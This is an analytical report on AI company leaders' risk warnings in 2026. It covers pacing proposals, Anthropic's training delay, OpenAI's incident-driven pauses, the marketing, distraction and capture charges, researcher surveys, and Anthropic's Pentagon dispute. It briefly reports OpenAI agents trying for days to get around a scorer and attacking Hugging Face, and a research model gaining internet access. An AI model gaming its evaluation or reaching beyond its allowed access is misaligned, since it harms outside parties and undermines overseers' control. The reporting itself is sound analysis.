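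Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's earlier policy proposals into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. He said the ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people who circulate a bill are telling legislators what they want. His argument is stronger, because an essay commits its author to very little, while legislators will start from a draft bill and probably weaken it as they compromise. Amodei has since accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, and his November outline is later and stricter. The next bill that Anthropic supports will therefore be better evidence of its position than either the draft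 or the outline.

OpenAI's proposal depends on agreement between companies. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They would measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It might also push companies towards reinforcement learning, training by trial and error that can make a model much more capable without improving its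 predictions of text.

A shared limit would address the complaint that no company can slow down alone, if the companies could agree on a better measure and competition law allowed the agreement. OpenAI has not explained what would happen to a company that refused to join or cheated.

Google DeepMind has committed itself mainly through voluntary agreements. Hassabis said in Davos in January that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, and in December it was one of six companies that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. These are useful steps, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and Google will probably never have to pause if every country must join first.

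### What the companies have given up

Supporting a future law requires no sacrifice from a company until the law passes, so its commercial choices are better evidence of how seriously it takes its warnings. Calvin's nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces with Amodei's reply, are largely about such choices.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude lead 26 percent of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on speeding up AI research. | This is ordinary business, and it predates the call for pacing. |
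| It dropped its unilateral pause commitments and wrote a weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules on internal use of models. | The company needed flexibility. |
| It sent Congress a misleading letter about Claude's hacking incidents, commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and shared the draft bill. | Anthropic could have handled these better. |

The reply about ordinary business doesn't answer Calvin's question, which is whether that business fits the warnings Anthropic had been giving about AI since at least 2023. Amodei gives a better answer elsewhere in the exchange, where he argues that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier. Staying there takes chips and fast research, so the spending is consistent with his strategy, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any amount of acceleration.

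Amodei also listed choices from the past year that he says helped safety and cost Anthropic money. The company backed California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, held back Mythos, fell out with the Pentagon, refused to sell to companies based in China, and gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. In an older example, Amodei told CFR's *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months.

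Coxon's evidence partly supports Amodei. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would come next, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He had been at the company for only four months, so he may have missed things, but he resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested.

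Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial sale of shares on record. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The money from the listing makes a delay easier to afford, but Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect growth and whose losses will be visible every day. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but they are free to decide how much weight to give that purpose.

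Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this mainly to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security.

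Anthropic made two smaller changes at the same time. It paused general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei calls this wait an experiment, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for much stronger models.

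People disagree about how much the six-week training delay matters. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate is plausible because pretraining is only one stage of development and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

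The estimate shows that a six-week delay by one company is a very small step towards the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The delay could still have been worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training the model, and better protection against theft could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

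Another reader of StanislavKrym asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Only people inside the company could settle this. Someone replied that a false announcement this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward, which is reassuring as long as enough employees know the original schedule.

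OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents involving its models. On August 18, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the resulting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

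Together these pauses lasted about three and a half weeks, and they covered only part of OpenAI's work. Anthropic acted without an incident, which is better if the aim is to avoid one. But OpenAI stopped because of something it had observed and later disclosed publicly, so outsiders now know of at least one event that will make it stop, while they have no comparable example for Anthropic.

### What inconsistent conduct would prove

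If critics are right that the companies' conduct falls well short of their warnings, the most cynical explanation is that the leaders do not believe what they say. They may also believe it but lack the will to act on it, or competition may punish any company that acts on its beliefs. Stanciuc favours this last explanation, writing that Hubinger's reply to Coxon exposes "not hypocrisy but a trap". *Anthropic and Dario's Dream* offers a different criticism, that Anthropic is honest but deeply mistaken about how hard the problem is. In that case, its conduct would match its beliefs well enough.

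None of these explanations makes the three claims false. If an engineer warns that a bridge is unsafe but drives across it every morning, people should still inspect the bridge. The claims that AI is powerful, beneficial and dangerous should likewise be judged on evidence such as laboratory trials, software flaws and the behaviour of agents in tests, most of which would be the same even if every chief executive were a hypocrite. The leaders' conduct matters only where a claim rests on their word, as Amodei's estimate of 25 percent does.

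The better-hands premise is that total risk will be lower with this company at the frontier, because its people will choose well when safety and commercial advantage conflict. Insincere or weak-willed leaders undermine that premise. Competitive pressure does too, although it is the most forgiving explanation for a company's failure to act on its warnings. If the pressure is strong enough to determine what a company does, it hardly matters which company has the technology.

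A company can fall short of its own warnings and still be safer than its rivals, so the premise depends on how the companies compare. Their conduct in 2026 doesn't support a simple ranking. Anthropic dropped its clearest promise to stop, then delayed a model when no incident had forced it to. OpenAI stopped because of incidents that better precautions might have prevented, then tightened its controls and proposed a shared limit. Coxon, one of the few people who have worked at both companies and spoken openly about it, did not call either company responsible.

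The trap is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Soares thinks a company in this position must do everything possible to change the circumstances. Amodei's outline of a law, the embedded evaluators and OpenAI's offer of a shared limit are real attempts to do so. But Anthropic's weak draft bill and Amodei's insistence that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable" are evidence that Anthropic is doing less than this. Amodei's position matters because a pause depends on whether governments and companies think others would join it, and few people are better placed to influence that than the head of a leading AI company.

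## The charge that warnings of danger serve as marketing, distraction or lobbying

Critics who think the companies fall short of their own warnings often ask why they issue them at all. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. *Brave (in a) new world*, an article about medical chatbots, reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. Signers did not have to back any rule or promise anything, so a company gave up very little by signing.

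In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk went further and called for slower development. An Associated Press reporter asked what they had to gain, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Critics have given three answers:

- **Marketing:** danger advertises how powerful the product is.
- **Distraction:** talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does.
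- **Regulatory capture:** the companies want rules that favour the firms they bind.

People often treat the charges of marketing, distraction and lobbying as one, though each needs different evidence. A chief executive who sincerely fears extinction could still distract the public from other problems, and a campaign that frightens customers away could still produce laws that favour the company.

### Danger as advertising

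Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour uses it in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) to explain why an industry would announce that its product might kill everyone. He argues that a machine that could destroy humanity must be very powerful, so investors may conclude that it deserves a huge share of society's resources. Seymour also thinks the extinction scenario rests on a mistake. He argues that a language model has no more of a goal than a thermostat does, and that researchers call a regularity in its output a goal, then treat that goal as a real cause that can generate further goals such as survival.

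Events have weakened that second argument. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get around a scorer and attacked Hugging Face in the process. It made no practical difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had real goals or only behaved as if they did.

Other critics share Seymour's suspicion. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the criticism to politicians too. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast, criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat". Sanders has no AI to sell, so a marketing motive can't explain the panel. Leigh Phillips argued the opposite case in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published a day after Seymour's essay. Phillips accepts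 that there is hype, but thinks the dangers are real and wants unions and governments to confront them instead of demonising whistleblowers.

If the marketing charge is right, we would expect companies to use danger in their advertising, and Anthropic has done so at least once. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial the company ran during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. The commercial opens with a burning house, then a voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and the picture cuts to a cemetery. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions". Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. But the ad promotes Anthropic's conscience more than Claude's power, and that appeal works only on viewers who already believe AI is dangerous.

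If the charge were right, we would also expect company leaders to exaggerate what their models can do, but the evidence mostly goes against this. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had predicted fast progress and rates his own forecasts better than most. His comparison is also about capabilities, and a leader could be accurate about those while exaggerating the chance of extinction.

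### What investors were told

If warnings of danger are a sales pitch to investors, they should make investors want to buy. In mid-September, Lennard (2026) noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the latest warnings. This is weak evidence against the charge, because share prices move for many reasons and the fall was in other companies' stock, as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares by then. Anthropic's record listing two months later is no stronger as evidence for the charge, because investors may have bought the shares for the company's revenue and despite its warnings.

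When a company sells shares to the public, the warnings in its registration filing are poor evidence of whether its leaders are sincere or making a sales pitch. American securities law requires the company to describe material risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves one out, so lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong. A company would disclose that its models might behave dangerously whether its leaders feared the danger or thought it remote. The disclosure also concerns losses to shareholders, such as those from a lawsuit or a ban, rather than human extinction.

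Comparing what a company tells the public with what it tells investors is more useful. The Center for AI Safety found a contrast between Anthropic's public warnings about self-improving AI and its pitch to investors. The two statements are consistent, and anyone who believes the dual-use argument would make both, even though the contrast looks bad.

### Extinction and present harms

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the known harms of AI, and that it came just as Americans were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the new round of warnings was "deprioritizing" dangers that exist today, including military AI.

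Companies have an obvious reason to prefer talking about the more distant danger. An essay in Undark says that pointing to a hypothetical threat tak"far less sacrifice" than dealing with immediate harms. According to Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), the apocalypse story misdirects regulators as well as opponents. The complaint dates back at least to the one-sentence statement. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today.

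If warnings of extinction distract people, those who hear them should care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each followed by the article's opening lines. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how much it would matter.

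Reading the extinction headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did.

One result favoured the distraction charge. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

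The results are good evidence that frightening people about extinction doesn't stop them caring about other harms. But people can rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, as newspapers and legislatures must when space and time are limited. Reading five headlines once is also quite different from hearing warnings for years.

Polls from autumn 2026 fit the experiments. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported that 64 percent of Americans held that view. About 8 in 10 called it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI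 but not stop it, and worried about jobs. People evidently still worried about jobs after weeks of headlines about extinction, although neither poll can show whether they would have worried more without those headlines.

Institutions may react differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, leaves open how warnings of danger affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

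A philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each of them. One step is that extinction talk increased hype and investment, which then drew attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led to the investment, which then led to fear of extinction. Another step is that extinction talk made technology executives prominent in public debate. The analysis accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they could do so without mentioning extinction.

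### Rules that favour the firms they bind

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a libertarian version of the charge, that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

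Regulatory capture can work through the cost of compliance. Suppose that outside testing costs every developer $20 million a year. A company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford that, but a start-up with 30 employees can't. Fear makes such a rule easier to pass, because voters will accept fewer suppliers of a technology they think might kill them. If the companies want to limit competition this way, we should expect them to favour rules that are expensive for newcomers and leave their own practices alone.

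Anthropic's leaked draft bill partly fits that prediction, if Nathan Calvin was right that it would have made dangerous models very hard to block. Amodei's November outline fits less well, since it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one would also slow the leading company most. Rules that apply only to frontier models do not affect start-ups, at least until they get close to the frontier. A company with a narrow lead might still welcome a rule that slowed everyone equally, because it would protect that lead.

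Some critics think the proposals are too weak. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's September ideas "relatively toothless". That was a fair description of voluntary steps, but it came before the November outline. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because a toothless rule can't keep competitors out, though it could help prevent a stricter one. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols while no law existed.

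Regulatory capture also requires a government willing to regulate. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that government intervention would be "critical", but by September 2026 President Trump saw no need for new rules and was calling the supposed danger a "HOAX" meant to benefit China. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had asked for regulation for several years. That record is consistent with both sincerity and a long campaign for favourable rules, so the content of a company's proposals is better evidence of its motives than how often it has asked for regulation.

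People who fear extinction also have reason to worry about regulatory capture. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented in the forum discussion *AI regulation is unsafe* that supporters of regulation had not thought very much about how capture might undermine efforts to reduce the risk. For example, a few large companies could help write a weak rule and then cite their compliance as proof of safety.

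### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (October 2026) calls all three accusations "clearly false". He argues that independent experts are just as worried, that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

To support the first reason, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority.

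The previous survey in the series suggests some caution about the exact figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It found that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher because some researchers gave much higher figures than most.

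The researchers who answered may also differ from those who didn't. About 20,000 received invitations to the 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and she and her colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were. In an extreme case of self-selection, people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began.

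A larger survey appears to contradict Alexander, but both results can be right. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question about what worried them most, and concluded that existential danger was not the main concern. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening.

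Two other surveys suggest that concern is broad among researchers, but that they don't agree much on the reasons. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of AI experts said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

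These figures refute the idea that company publicists invented the fear. Alexander's stronger claim, that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, requires comparing the two groups, which individual estimates allow only roughly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10 to 25, Musk at 10 to 30, Hinton at 10 to 20 and Bengio at 20 percent, with Yudkowsky above 95 percent and LeCun below 0.01 percent. The two company heads are close to Hinton and Bengio and far below Yudkowsky, who doesn't sell AI models. But these are famous people with well-known opinions, and they don't represent anyone else.

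Alexander also overstates the independence of some of the people he cites. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. He lists Paul Christiano among those who left the industry, but Christiano had announced a month earlier that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit, as Chivers reported. Alexander's point still holds, because Bengio and most of the surveyed academics have no such ties.

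His second reason is more persuasive. Amodei discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record of the discussion is 62 pages long. By 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he hoped organisations developing AI could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one of OpenAI's leaders saw talk of danger as a distraction from business.

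The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said the concerns went back decades and called the theory that they were public relations "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But an old belief can still become useful later. Seymour notes that fear of extinction was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, so the warning helped launch a company as early as 2015.

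The third reason is that the plots would be bad business, which seems right for the industry as a whole. In a country where 64 percent of adults already think AI is moving too fast, a company that wanted to be left alone would be unlikely to tell people that its products might kill them. A single company may still gain from looking more responsible than its rivals, as Anthropic tried to do in its commercial.

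Alexander's reply works well against critics who allege a conspiracy, but Lennard and Seymour don't allege one. Lennard says the executives' beliefs don't matter to her argument, and Seymour doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon, whose resignation prompted the September debate. Both object to the effects of the warnings, and showing that the speakers are sincere can't answer that objection.

### What a motive can show

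A suspicious motive can make a claim weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's next model is dangerous. Suppose also that the company would certainly give a warning if the model was dangerous, and would give one a third of the time if it wasn't. Hearing a warning should then raise the estimate to 25 percent. On the most cynical view, the company would give the same warning whatever the facts were, because warnings are good for business. The estimate should then stay at 10 percent, not fall below it.

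A company's motive therefore matters much more when outsiders have to take its word than when they can check its claims. They have to take its word, for example, on how its unreleased models behave or how likely its chief executive thinks disaster is. But METR's staff read the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and their findings would be just as valid whatever OpenAI hoped to gain.

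Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Reassuring testimony can be self-interested too. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Sacks is a technology investor, though these interests don't prove either of them wrong.

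Guesses about motive are also easy to make but hard to test. The US and Chinese governments each thought the warnings served the other side. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, Trump said talk of AI risk was designed to help China, while China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

### How a sincere warning can serve its author

A company's warning about AI can be honest and still serve its interests. If its leaders believe that AI is dangerous and that they are more careful than their rivals, they will conclude that they should build it first. As Seymour puts it, "The risk is the justification". The belief also helps them recruit idealistic staff and ask governments for help against less careful developers.

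Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, directs this objection at Alexander himself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) discusses Alexander's opposition to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that worried employees should immediately stop work and raise the alarm. Alexander wants to keep open another plan, in which the good companies get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their systems safer, and release them only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin compares this with an American entrepreneur's openly domineering call to win the race. The tone is very different, but he thinks the two plans amount to "basically the exact same thing", since both require the good side to accelerate.

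This is too strong if the careful company really would spend its lead on safety, because the outcome could then be very different. But outsiders would see the same acceleration under either plan until the company was supposed to stop. They also have more reason to doubt the conclusion that this company should lead than to doubt the warning, because the conclusion favours the company. Buterin himself accepts the warning, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his estimate of the chance of doom as 10 percent.

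## Military contracts

A company that claims to develop AI more carefully than its rivals also has to choose its customers. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun or expanded work for the American military, the customer that critics find hardest to reconcile with the companies' warnings. In early 2026, Anthropic came into dispute with the Pentagon over two uses of its models. In the lawsuits that followed, both sides had to explain which military uses a developer may refuse.

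### From bans to contracts

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy. It kept a rule against using the models to develop weapons or harm people, but it could now help the Pentagon with tasks such as cybersecurity. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for them. The military began using Claude that year "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

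In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons after its employees protested against a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis and another Google executive explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals including national security.

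By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI in war at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and they show what the Pentagon wanted to buy, which may differ from how soldiers later used it.

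*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best public account of the military uses one company allowed. By January 2026, Anthropic's military terms permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

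Anthropic could enforce those two limits only through the contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts, so it had no way of finding out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the limits. It also could not change a model or shut it down once the military had installed it. This later helped Anthropic in court, because without access it could not easily sabotage the software.

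### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

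Anthropic had a different reason for each prohibition. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", so spying on Americans could be lawful and still do serious harm. A better model might remove the first objection but would strengthen the second.

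The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 added to the distrust. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation had made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection to that use of its technology.

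Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

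Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

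OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had asked for. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance a few days later. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and outsiders have little means of testing either company's account because they cannot see how the military uses the models.

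### Why one designation fell and the other stood

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that define the risk differently. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive power to review designations under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement law | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
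| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, by 2 to 1 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product so that it fails to function |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Outcome | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about hacks and other covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. In her reading, being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. By the time of the ruling, its lawyers no longer argued that Anthropic had special access to its deployed models, and relied mainly on the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company.

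The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with that reading of section 3252, but it was applying the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic restricts Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber" forever. The majority's main fear, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), was of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

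Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive, subversive acts because the 2018 law lists it beside words such as "sabotage". On the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

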